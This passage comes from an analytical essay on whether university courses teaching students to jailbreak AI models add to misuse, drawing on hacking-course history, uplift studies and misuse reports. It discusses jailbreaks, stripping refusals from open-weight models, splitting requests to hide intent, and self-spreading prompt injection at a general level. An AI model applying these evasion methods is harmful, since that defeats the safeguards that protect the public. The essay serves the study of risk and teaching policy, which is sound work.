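The classes were also small. If each student independently had a 17 per cent chance of misusing the training, and any misuse would come to light, a class of 16 would still have a clean record about one time in twenty (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). With 100 students, the same would be true if each had a 3 per cent chance. A clean record from a few small classes can therefore rule out only frequent misuse, and only if someone would have noticed it.

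### What changed the profession's view

The profession became more tolerant of these courses but never fully agreed about them. The Register's 2007 report on Bowne's class describes hacking courses as more mature and more accepted than before, and traces their spread from hobbyist groups to specialist companies and then to colleges. The University of Virginia later promoted its own malware course in *Students Learn Defensive Computer Wizardry in 'Dark Arts' Course*. The University of Calgary's calendar still lists *Spam and Spyware*, though the entry doesn't show whether students still write either.

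There is no opinion survey to explain the change, but Ford and Allen's account suggests two reasons. Nothing terrible had happened at Calgary, and people in the industry had met Aycock at their own conferences and found "a reasonable man doing what he considers the right thing". Demand for trained staff probably helped too, since Bowne's students and some employers in the spam business saw the training as a qualification.

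Opinion changed less on whether students should write malware, the exercise that had started the dispute. Ford and Allen weighed the benefits, including the excitement that helps students learn, but still concluded that making malware in class wasn't worth the trouble. They had students experiment with harmless programs that used some of the same techniques, much as AVIEN had proposed in 2003. Ledin was still arguing his case in 2011, when the computer scientist Mark Guzdial answered him. The objection by then was about what belongs in an undergraduate degree, as the title of Guzdial's *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready* indicates.

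### What carries over to AI

Ledin's argument that virus writers didn't need him applies to jailbreaks that are already public, because a student could learn as much about those from a search. It applies less well to a new universal jailbreak for a leading model. FAR.AI's tests showed that finding one takes real expertise, and a good course might supply some of it. Aycock said that the valuable thing his course offered was organised knowledge, which an attacker may value too.

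The objection about existing specimens also applies to jailbreaks, except that an old jailbreak, unlike an old virus, may stop working on a hosted model once the provider blocks it. A teacher can get around this by keeping an old open-weight model on which the jailbreak still works. Telafici's complaint applies too, since one more jailbreak from a student isn't much of a discovery after AISI's results.

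The claim that attacking is the wrong skill is weaker for AI. Antivirus companies had tens of thousands of viruses and didn't need students to write more. AI developers do need new attacks, so a student who finds a new jailbreak and reports it directly helps the defence. AI developers are also friendlier to such teaching. Anthropic supplied guest lecturers for Harvard's session on jailbreaks, whereas Sophos threatened Aycock's students with unemployment.

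The danger of an accident is where the comparison is least exact. A virus spreads by itself, so one careless student with a disk could have infected strangers. A jailbreak does nothing until a person sends it to a model. (Prompt injection is closer to a virus, because planted text can act on any agent that happens to read it. Text that told the agent to pass it on could, in principle, spread without further human help.)

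But a jailbreak is easier to take out of the laboratory than a virus, because it can be copied as plain text, and a short one can be memorised. Calgary could require students to build in a mechanism that stopped their malware from running outside the laboratory, but a jailbreak written in English can't include one. A class also can't disconnect from the internet while it is attacking a hosted model. The model's provider can at least block the jailbreak, whereas nobody could block an escaped virus on every computer exposed to it.

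Seneker's point about the cost of a degree hardly applies to a course that puts its materials online, as Portland State's does, because a would-be attacker can use them without enrolling. Aycock, by contrast, chose the students for his spam and spyware course partly by their grades and essays, checked who was in the room, and had them sign an agreement that covered the course material.

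## How a course could add to the misuse of AI

A course adds to the misuse of AI only if four things are true of the same student. The student means to do harm, whether at enrolment or later, and would not have learned the skill without the course. The attack still works outside the classroom, and the model's output gives the student something dangerous.

### The arithmetic

The number of added misusers to expect from one class is roughly the class size multiplied by four probabilities:

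expected added misusers = N × a × b × c × d

Here N is the number of students, a is the share who mean harm, b is the share of that group who would not have learned the skill elsewhere, c is the chance that the attack still works, and d is the chance that the output is dangerous. Multiplying the result by the average damage per misuser gives the expected harm.

Suppose that a class has 200 students and that 0.5 per cent of them, or one student, means harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this student would not have learned to jailbreak anyway, and a 20 per cent chance that the technique still works on a model outside. To be pessimistic, let d be 1, so that every working attack yields something dangerous. Then

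200 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.02,

or one added misuser for every 50 such classes. These figures are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for a real course.

Now suppose that the students learn to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. No provider can repair the altered copy, so c rises to 100 per cent and the answer to 0.1, or one added misuser for every ten classes. Changing b matters as well:

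| Illustrative case (200 students, 0.5% mean harm) | Would not have learned it elsewhere | Still works outside | Added misusers per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of jailbreak, hosted model | 10% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Altered open-weight model | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Altered open-weight model, instructions easy to find | 2% | 100% | 0.02 |
| New jailbreak discovered in class, hosted model | 100% | 20% | 0.2 |

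An altered model is permanent, but the course adds little to misuse if instructions for making one are easy to find. A jailbreak that the class discovers itself ranks worst in the table because nobody could have looked it up, even though the provider will probably block it.

Halving any factor in this product halves the result, so the most important factor is the one that could plausibly vary most. Raising the chance that the attack works from 20 to 100 per cent multiplies the result by five, and raising the chance that the student needed the course from 10 to 100 per cent multiplies it by ten. The severity of the damage matters most because it could vary by a factor of millions, from a rude poem to an epidemic. Teachers can also influence severity more easily than students' intentions, since they choose what students practise on.

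### Who misuses AI

The share of students who mean harm is the hardest number to find. Records of real misuse describe some misusers but don't show how common such people are among students.

The most detailed recent record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage campaign run from Changsha, China, against about fifty organisations. The operators took students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Their AI agents also searched security products for unknown flaws while the operators were away. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering.

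One of the two had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The case shows that undergraduates can take part in serious attacks, so estimates of the share of students who mean harm shouldn't be zero. But Anthropic doesn't connect the two students' skills with any course in attacking AI, and the case isn't evidence that teaching led them to take part.

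Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from such cases either, because Anthropic selected them as its most notable, and a provider sees only the misuse it catches on its own service. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That is a small number for a year at a large provider, but it counts only the people who were caught, and nobody knows how many were students.

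The methods these people used are more informative. A group in Yemen working on guided weapons hid the purpose of its software and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed it. A platform serving virologists used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Several groups used stolen access keys, which made their traffic look like somebody else's. A jailbreaking class might well cover how to divide requests, but it wouldn't teach anyone to steal keys, and people can try a more permissive model without taking a class.

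### What a student could learn elsewhere

Someone who wants lessons in jailbreaking can buy them. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* takes about 25 hours and costs $1,199, or $839.30 on sale. Buyers attack models in an online playground, keep notes on each attempt, and compare their approach with recorded solutions. One of the course's three projects concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. Buyers can earn a certificate through a 24-hour exam. They need only basic familiarity with tools like ChatGPT, and they get access as soon as they pay, which leaves no time to vet them.

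Complete beginners can also take a course, McCarthy's *AI Jailbreaking for Beginners*, which offers live lessons, office hours and a practice model that gets harder to break as the student improves. McCarthy used to be the lead moderator of a large online forum for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks, and describes the forum as free research for AI companies, which could train their models on what its members posted.

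AI companies also pay people to practise attacking AI models. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online Arena where members of the public compete to make models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a prompt injection contest that began in October 2026. The Arena has about 15,000 members, and its most successful early competitor was a lawyer from Melbourne. It now offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and, for the best performers, a route into paid testing work.

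The sponsors presumably think that what they learn from the attacks is worth the risk of training more attackers. Their judgment is some evidence about the risk, because these companies have a lot to lose if they are wrong. But contestants' attacks reach the people who can fix them, and the public Arena uses simulated environments and models with their safeguards on. The sponsors' judgment doesn't apply to a university exercise without those arrangements.

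Ledin's reply to critics of his virus course, that attackers didn't need him, has become more plausible now that attackers can enrol elsewhere by credit card. But a course can still help them in ways that free material often doesn't. A beginner may find a working prompt in a forum post, but won't learn from it why a different one failed. A course supplies practice, someone to explain the failure, and the confidence to try again. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that even an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". If he is right, a semester of coached practice could make a real difference to a beginner's ability.

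Skill certainly affects what people get out of a model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices work on biology problems with the help of leading models. The models often scored higher when they answered alone, so the novices were failing to get the best from them. A course that taught people to question a model well could raise their ability to do harm without mentioning jailbreaks. (So could a course on using AI for homework.)

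The argument about confidence has less evidence to support it. Wen and colleagues found that students felt more capable after the Tacoma activity, but nobody has measured whether feeling capable makes a person more likely to misuse a skill.

Learn Prompting and McCarthy sell practice and feedback, so a university course makes the most difference to students who wouldn't have paid for a private one or kept trying alone. These students are likely to have only a weak intention to misuse AI, or none until later. Determined attackers are the most dangerous people to teach, but they are also the least likely to need a course. Multiplying students' average need for the course by the average severity of the harm they might do would therefore overestimate the expected harm. This is less reassuring in the case of a student who learns the skill for honest reasons and develops a grievance years later.

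### Whether the attack still works outside

The 20 per cent estimate of the chance that a technique still works averages very different cases. In two tests about six months apart, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get leading systems to answer biological misuse requests. The first took an expert ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. Safeguards were much weaker on other models and for other subjects, and sometimes a model answered a malicious request without any jailbreak.

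In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attacks, but the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost less than $300 to break. A student who has learned how jailbreaks work can switch to a weaker model if a stronger one resists.

This affects the calculation. Suppose a technique has a 20 per cent chance of working on any one model, and that a misuser tries it on five. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

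1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

and the expected number of added misusers would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07. The chances aren't really independent, because models often share weaknesses and developers copy each other's defences. But c should still be the chance of success on at least one model good enough for the purpose, which is higher than the chance of success on whichever model the class happened to attack.

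Open-weight models are the extreme case because, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) points out, removing their refusals takes few resources and nobody can patch the copies. The damage an altered copy could do depends on how capable the model is, and an altered copy of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, would be a serious tool for cyberattacks. AISI has since found that both performed on cyber tasks about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

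### What a misuser gains

A jailbroken model may still give bad answers. This is hard to test with bomb instructions, since checking them is dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. Jailbroken answers were consistently less accurate, and in the worst case accuracy in mathematics fell by 92 per cent. A novice may be unable to tell when such an answer is wrong.

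Better jailbreaks degrade a model's answers less. With its universal jailbreaks, AISI obtained forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. AISI's specialists were looking for attacks that kept answers accurate, whereas Nikolić and colleagues tested existing attacks. As students on a course get better at jailbreaking, the forbidden answers they obtain are therefore likely to become more useful.

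Even accurate answers don't necessarily enable a person to do anything. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers have compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

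In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, however, novices with AI did not complete the core tasks more often than those without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people, 81 per cent of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so participants with AI already had part of what a jailbreak would have given them. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource.

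That result is less reassuring than it looks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the group with AI got further through nearly every procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. The models tested are also now old. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can carry out some biological design work themselves, which removes part of what a novice used to have to learn.

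It isn't clear that more skill with the model would have changed the result. AISI says that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier users of AI did not do significantly better on the cell-culture task. Everyone in that trial had four hours of training in using language models beforehand, but none of these studies tested a semester of such training.

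In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), participants planned simulated attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For all but the nuclear part, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject, which makes them much like undergraduates. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The experts sometimes judged the model's instructions to be as good as a specialist's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks, and someone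 with a good plan would still have to make the weapon.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards. If ordinary questions are enough to get this information, a course in jailbreaking adds little to the risk of misuse. If stronger safeguards made dangerous answers harder to get by asking, a working jailbreak would be more useful, and a course that teaches people to find one could add more to the risk.

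Hacking differs from biology because it needs no laboratory and a model can do much of the work directly. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media organisations in 2026 and took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions. The company says that a year earlier, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators. The activist may not have been a beginner, since they used a custom-built scanner to find stolen keys. But Anthropic concludes from its analysis of banned accounts that high-risk users are now distinguished from low-risk ones by how they organise AI agents to do the work, which it calls orchestration, rather than by technical skill. If this is right, universities should worry at least as much about lessons in running teams of hacking agents as about lessons in jailbreaking.

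### Small chances of very large harm

An average can hide most of the danger. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a typical added misuser does $10,000 of damage, but that one in 10,000 helps to cause a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The catastrophe then contributes

$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million

to the expected damage per misuser, a hundred times as much as everything else. At 0.02 added misusers per class, the ordinary damage comes to $200 a class and the catastrophe to $20,000. The catastrophe would remain the larger part unless its probability fell below one in a million.

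No experiment, least of all one with 153 participants, can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero, but forecasts are a partial substitute. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold increase is well above the range found in 2025. The forecast also covers everyone with access to AI, and a university class could account for only a tiny part of the added risk.

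Real cases in biology don't yet show whether a course would add to misuse. The five that Anthropic describes involved working scientists whose expertise came from their profession, and the company doesn't accuse them of intending harm. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel warns against both dismissing these findings and overreacting to them, and is encouraged that Anthropic disrupted the activity. That encouragement should be modest, because the operator of the virologists' platform was back within days after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it.

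An obvious weakness of the argument from tiny probabilities is that it could be used to condemn almost anything. A microbiology degree gives a would-be poisoner more relevant skill than a jailbreaking class does, and few people want to abolish microbiology degrees. A student trained by the course might also prevent a catastrophe, and that chance is just as hard to estimate. The argument is more convincing when applied to a particular exercise. Practising on a made-up password instead of on questions about pathogens keeps the most dangerous outputs out of the classroom and has very little downside, though students still leave with the skill.

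### Skills, artefacts and outputs

The calculation so far has counted students, which is right for skills because a skill stays with the person who learned it unless they make the effort to teach it. Skills also lose value as models change, though understanding why a jailbreak worked should stay useful longer than its exact wording.

Artefacts, such as saved prompts and altered models, can reach people who never enrolled. For these, N is the number of people who get the file. If a student posts an altered model and 2,000 strangers download it, then with the same illustrative percentages as before,

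2,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 1.00 × 1 = 1.

That is ten times the figure for the whole class of 200, and it is probably too low, because people who look for a model without safeguards are more likely than students to want it for something bad. The student who posted the model may have meant no harm. A saved jailbreak prompt can spread in the same way until the provider blocks it.

Harmful outputs can still be misused after the jailbreak that produced them stops working. Once a student at Portland State has a convincing phishing message or a program that encrypts files, no AI provider can withdraw it. An output usually has fewer uses than the skill of jailbreaking, since a phishing message can't be turned into a recipe for a toxin. But anyone who finds the output in a shared folder can use it as is, without taking the course.

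## What students have done with attack skills

The most direct evidence of what students do after learning to attack comes from the United Arab Emirates University, where security researcher Zouheir Trabelsi had students practise attacks in a laboratory cut off from the university's network. He then looked for the same attacks on the network itself and found that they increased each time students did the exercise.

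### Attacks on the campus network

*Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes an exercise that taught students two attacks that use false address information to misdirect traffic between computers. One cuts off the victim's connection, and the other secretly routes traffic between two computers through the attacker's, where it can be read. Each time students practised these attacks, their own laptops sent considerably more malicious packets (small units of network traffic) into the university network. *Switch's CAM Table Poisoning Attack* (Trabelsi, 2012) reports the same pattern after an exercise on attacking the switches that direct traffic inside a network.

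The class is the most likely cause of these rises, because they follow it every time and consist of the attack it has just taught. Trabelsi's logs are therefore some of the best evidence that teaching attacks can lead to more misuse. They also support Robert Vibert's objection to the Calgary virus course, that students can take the method home with them.

In a later study, *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*, Trabelsi and Ibrahim describe exercises on three denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer or network so that other people can't use it. About 85 per cent of the students said they had tried the attacks outside the laboratory, according to Alashwali's (2014) summary in *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education*. The university's intrusion detection system, which monitors for signs of an attack, also detected considerably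 more of these attacks each semester after the lesson.

The startling 85 per cent figure could include anything from harmless experiments to serious attacks, because all of them can happen "outside the laboratory". A student who flooded a spare laptop at home and hurt nobody would answer yes. So would a student who knocked a flatmate offline as a joke, which is wrong, or one who took down the enrolment system on deadline day, which is serious.

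The logs are more specific, because they record attacks on somebody else's network. But they don't show motives, since a student who wonders whether the attack works on real equipment sends much the same packets as one who wants to read a classmate's messages. The number of packets also doesn't show how many students were involved. One laptop sending 100,000 packets adds as much to the total as 100 laptops sending 1,000 each, and some denial-of-service attacks work by sending a great many. The abstracts of Trabelsi's two papers report a considerable rise but don't give its size or the number of students responsible.

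Researchers could better separate curiosity from malice if they sorted the logs by target and duration. A student who tries an attack for ten minutes and never repeats it is probably curious, while one who attacks the same classmate for a week and disguises the source of the traffic probably isn't. Researchers could also add a comparison class that only heard a lecture about the attack. Some of those students would look up the tool anyway, so only the difference between the two classes would be due to the practical exercise. Campus logs would still miss a student who attacked a stranger from home.

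In *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), Trabelsi and McCoey used logs and student surveys and found "potentially a high risk of inappropriate and illegal behavior". They still recommended that universities teach attack and defence in practical exercises alongside lectures, and proposed steps to reduce the risk. The book chapter *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills* (2021) repeats the finding and the recommendation.

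Two of Trabelsi's other papers report the same combination of benefit and concern. Trabelsi and Alketbi (2013), in *Using network packet generators and snort rules for teaching denial of service*, report a significant improvement in students' performance and "a major ethical concern". Trabelsi, Parambil and colleagues (2024) report essentially the same in *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach*, after an exercise on an attack that sends people to the wrong website. These papers do not independently confirm one another, because Trabelsi took part in all of them and some may describe the same students.

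Recommending the exercises despite a high risk of misuse is sound if the students' attacks did little damage and the training made them much better at defence. A count of malicious packets doesn't measure the damage or the improvement.

### Whether students intend harm

Alashwali surveyed 39 students, all women aged 20 to 24, in a security course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Each small group chose one of eight attacks, such as cracking a wireless network, and prepared a demonstration. Everyone signed a pledge to stay within the rules. The anonymous survey at the end did not ask whether students had tried an attack outside class. It asked whether they agreed that they might use their skills against real systems in a way that caused damage or loss, for example by stealing passwords. Thirty disagreed, four were neutral and five agreed.

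Five out of 39 is 13 per cent, about 25 times the share of ill-intentioned students assumed in the earlier illustrative calculation. The 13 per cent figure shouldn't be used in that calculation, because agreeing that one "may" do something is very different from doing it. Some people also answer surveys carelessly or as a joke, and two or three such answers would change the result a lot in a class of this size. The survey took place only after the course, so it can't show whether the course made anyone more willing to do harm. Alashwali suspects that an all-female class may have given a lower figure than a mixed one would, but the research on sex and computer crime that the paper cites has conflicting findings.

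The answers and Trabelsi's 85 per cent come from different students in different countries, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But if both are even roughly typical, most students who try an attack outside class don't mean to hurt anyone.

Alashwali also asked what would stop the students from doing damage, and let them choose more than one reason. Of the 38 who answered, 35 chose religion, 31 ethics, 22 the lack of an incentive and 18 fear of the law. One chose "Nothing can stop me". The importance of religion may be particular to Saudi Arabia, where the university requires every student to take four courses in Islamic culture. The answer about incentives is more worrying, because incentives can change after graduation.

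### What students write about their own learning

Hynninen, a teacher in Finland, came to a much more reassuring conclusion than Trabelsi. *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* (2023) covers a beginners' course in which students forged signatures, cracked passwords, built a phishing site and made ransomware, a program that locks files so that an attacker can demand payment. Over four years, 110 students chose a final assignment in which they described three things they had learned and how they might use them.

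Hynninen sorted the essays into overlapping groups. Students described attack skills or knowledge in 54 essays and defensive ones in 82. In 64 they said they could now defend systems or themselves, and in 12 they were unsure what use the knowledge would be. Four students described only learning to use a tool. Hynninen concluded that the other 106 had described their learning in an ethically sound way, and that the "horror scenarios" about teaching hacking were mostly "a non-issue" for these students.

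That conclusion is too generous. Hynninen found no ethical statement in 34 of the essays, so at least 30 of the 106 "sound" ones must have counted as sound only because the student wrote nothing worrying. Many of the statements in the other essays were weak. Hynninen cites "I now have more awareness about cyberattacks" as an example of an implicit ethical stance, but a future attacker could truthfully write the same sentence.

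The essays were also voluntary coursework that earned credit in place of another assignment, and a student with criminal plans would be unlikely to reveal them to the teacher. Hynninen taught the course and classified the essays alone, though a checklist drawn up in advance gave some protection against bias.

Hynninen accepts that students may have written what they thought a teacher wanted to read, but argues that this would itself show ethical thinking. It would at least show that they knew what others expected of them. This awareness has some value, because most students don't know their university's computer-use rules, according to research by Logan and Clarkson that Hynninen cites. But students can know the rules and still break them, and a teacher can't tell from an essay whether its author did.

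In the last of the four years, Hynninen added short questions to the weekly exercises about legal and illegal uses of the tools. The share of essays with some ethical statement rose from 68 to 88 per cent, which looks like a success for the questions. The yearly figures make it less convincing:

| Academic year | Essays | Attack skills or knowledge | Defensive skills or knowledge | Explicit ethical statement | Implicit ethical statement |
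|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 34 | 17 | 30 | 5 | 14 |
| 2020–21 | 24 | 6 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 2021–22 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 11 | 8 |
| 2022–23, with added questions | 24 | 22 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Explicit statements, such as a promise to test only one's own systems, hardly changed as a share of the essays (39 per cent, then 38). The whole increase came from implicit statements and amounts to about five students. Hynninen calls the result only a cautious indication that may not be statistically significant.

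The share of essays describing attack skills or knowledge changed much more that year, rising from about a third to over nine-tenths, while the share describing defensive ones fell from 82 to 38 per cent. Hynninen offers no explanation. Questions about illegal uses may have made students think of the tools more as weapons, or the change may reflect a different group of students, but with only one class a year it is impossible to tell.

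Hynninen also described the claims that such teaching creates criminals as mostly anecdotal. That was a fair description of much of the earlier writing, which relied on the opinions of teachers and security professionals. But Hynninen cites two of the papers from the Emirates in support of teaching attacks without mentioning what Trabelsi and colleagues had found in the logs. Where the opinions and the logs conflict, the logs deserve more weight because they record what students did.

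### How young offenders learn

Police evidence suggests that most young computer criminals learn their skills before university and outside it. The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) covers offenders aged 10 to 21. Online gaming is a common starting point. An opponent knocks a child out of a game by flooding the child's internet connection, and the child finds out how it was done and pays a website to do the same to others. Young offenders often learn to use such tools from videos before they talk to anyone on a forum. Some don't know that these attacks are a crime.

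The ages fit this account. ITPro's *Why young hackers turn to crime (it's not for money)* gives 17 as the average age of suspects in British cybercrime cases, compared with 37 for drug cases. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* cites interview-based research in which hacking began in early adolescence, years before university.

But these findings partly reflect whom the police studied. A study of people aged 10 to 21 will include few graduates, and a skilled adult who never gets caught won't appear in any police study. The agency's earlier report, *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), notes that it is based on a relatively small number of interviews with offenders. The evidence makes it unlikely that university courses are a main source of young offenders, but we can infer much less from it about a 22-year-old who takes such a course and later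 misuses what it taught.

The National Crime Agency says some people drift into computer crime through their jobs, using access and skills they acquired at work. It thinks they are unlikely to have taken the job in order to commit crime. A university course could lead a student who enrolled for honest reasons into crime in the same way, although the agency doesn't name courses as a route.

Of 67 young people involved in flooding attacks, eight, or 12 per cent, were known to the police to have gone on to more serious computer crimes. The agency says curiosity helped draw this minority further in, along with growing skill and the company they kept. It also found young offenders testing their skills on their own school's network, much as Trabelsi's students may have done on the university's. Most such experiments probably don't lead to more serious crime, but a university shouldn't treat them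 all as harmless.

A Dutch study used a stronger method to test whether being in education makes computer crime more or less likely. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) used records of all adults in the Netherlands whom police suspected of a crime between 2000 and 2012, including 870 suspected of computer crimes such as hacking. It compared each person's years in education with the same person's other years, so lasting traits, such as intelligence or a taste for risk, can't explain any difference.

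Suspects were less likely to commit traditional crimes in years when they were enrolled in education, but enrolment had no statistically significant link to computer crime. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues had predicted that enrolment would make computer crime more likely, because education provides technical knowledge and access to powerful networks. The result doesn't confirm that prediction, but with only 870 suspects the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Enrolment also covers every subject, so the result can't isolate the effect of learning to attack computers. It does undermine the assumption that being a student keeps people out of computer crime as it seems to keep them out of other crime.

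### Students who committed computer crimes

Students commit computer crimes, often against their own universities. *Understanding Cyber Threats Against the Universities, Colleges, and Schools* (2023) lists several cases. A student at Singapore Management University broke into the university's computers, raised his own examination grade from D+ to B and lowered other students' grades. He went to jail for 16 weeks. A student at the University of South Wales secretly installed software that recorded what staff typed, and collected the login details of 35 of them over 18 months. Tufts University expelled a student whom it accused of changing her own grades, though an expulsion is weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction.

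The list describes what these students did, or allegedly did, and how they were punished, but not which courses they had taken, so it can't show whether coursework played a part. In at least two of the cases, the motive was apparently better grades, which students may want whether or not they have been taught hacking. Being at the university also gave them a target they knew and could physically reach, whatever they were studying.

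One case comes closer to a link with education. *The Ethics of Hacking* (2015), an article by Radziwill and colleagues on whether to teach hacking, cites a news story about a student accused of hacking Canada's tax agency. According to its headline, the student had engaged in "ethical hacking", meaning hacking to find weaknesses rather than to do harm, while in high school. This is still not evidence against university courses, because the earlier hacking took place in high school, perhaps outside any class, and a teenager who enjoys breaking into computers may go on doing so with or without lessons. The same difficulty applies to the two undergraduates in Anthropic's account of the Changsha espionage campaign.

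Cases like these can't show whether a course made such crimes more common, because that depends on how students behave without the course. *Breaking Down the Stigma*, a review of research on autism and crime, cites a 2014 survey by Seigfried-Spellar and colleagues in which 60 per cent of 296 university students admitted to some form of deviant behaviour with computers. The category included online bullying as well as hacking, identity theft and writing viruses. If a university found that half the students from its hacking course had done something of the kind, that could be no worse than average.

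### What would carry over to AI courses

Students who learn to jailbreak a model will probably try it outside class at least as readily as Trabelsi's students tried their attacks. They already have chatbots on their phones, and an attempt takes a minute. Jailbreaks tried out of curiosity should also harm bystanders less than a flooding attack, which immediately disrupts other people on the campus network. They usually just put text on the student's own screen, though they may still break the provider's rules.

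A university would find it harder to observe this behaviour than Trabelsi did. It can see only activity on the accounts or machines it supplies, and a student with bad intentions has good reason to avoid those.

Students' intent would be easier to judge from logs of jailbreaking than from logs of network traffic, because jailbreaking logs contain words. Two malicious packets can look the same even if their senders had different aims, but a request for a rude limerick looks nothing like a series of questions about making a toxin. Some cases would still be doubtful, since a student testing a model's safeguards in good faith may also ask alarming questions. With students' consent, a cooperating provider could compare the requests of those who had practised jailbreaking with the requests of those who had only attended lectures on it, both before and after the course. Asking for consent would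 probably put off the students whose behaviour mattered most, so researchers would still learn more about curiosity than about serious misuse.

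## Whether learning to attack produces better defenders

Teaching students to attack carries some risk of misuse, which universities usually justify by arguing that people who have broken a system themselves become better at protecting systems. Supporters often point out that students enjoy these courses and feel they have learned a lot, but neither these reports nor test results establish that students do better work afterwards. The most direct test of the claim, a German experiment from 2007, found almost no difference between teaching attack and teaching defence.

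### The German experiment

*Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), a dissertation at the University of Mannheim, compared two three-day introductory computer security courses, one attack-based and one defence-based. More than 100 people applied for 48 places. Mink used a test to divide students into those with more and less prior knowledge, then randomly assigned the students in each group to one of the two courses. The percentages in the dissertation imply that about 22 students took the attack-based course and about 21 took the defence-based one. Most of them studied computer science at Aachen, where both courses took place.

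Both courses had the same lectures and differed only in the exercises that followed. For example, attack students practised removing the traces of a break-in, while defence students practised finding them. When the subject was networks, attack students intercepted passwords and defence students set up encrypted email.

At the end, everyone took the same practical test. Students had to secure a company's computer as if they had just become responsible for it. Mink had planted 12 problems in it, such as weak passwords and a program that was eavesdropping on the network, and added three tasks, for a maximum of 15 points. One of the problems was a decoy, a file that made a scanning tool report malware that wasn't there. It showed whether students would believe the tool without checking.

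Before and after the course, students also took a written knowledge test, with a maximum of 41 points, and completed a questionnaire about their attitudes and habits, scored from −12 to 24. Mink called the questionnaire an awareness test.

| Average score | Attack-based course | Defence-based course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| Practical test, little prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |
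| Practical test, much prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Knowledge test, little prior knowledge | 13.2 before, 26.0 after | 14.0 before, 23.1 after |
| Knowledge test, much prior knowledge | 26.0 before, 30.4 after | 25.8 before, 27.8 after |
| Awareness test, little prior knowledge | 9.7 before, 12.7 after | 13.8 before, 15.7 after |
| Awareness test, much prior knowledge | 14.6 before, 16.6 after | 13.4 before, 15.1 after |

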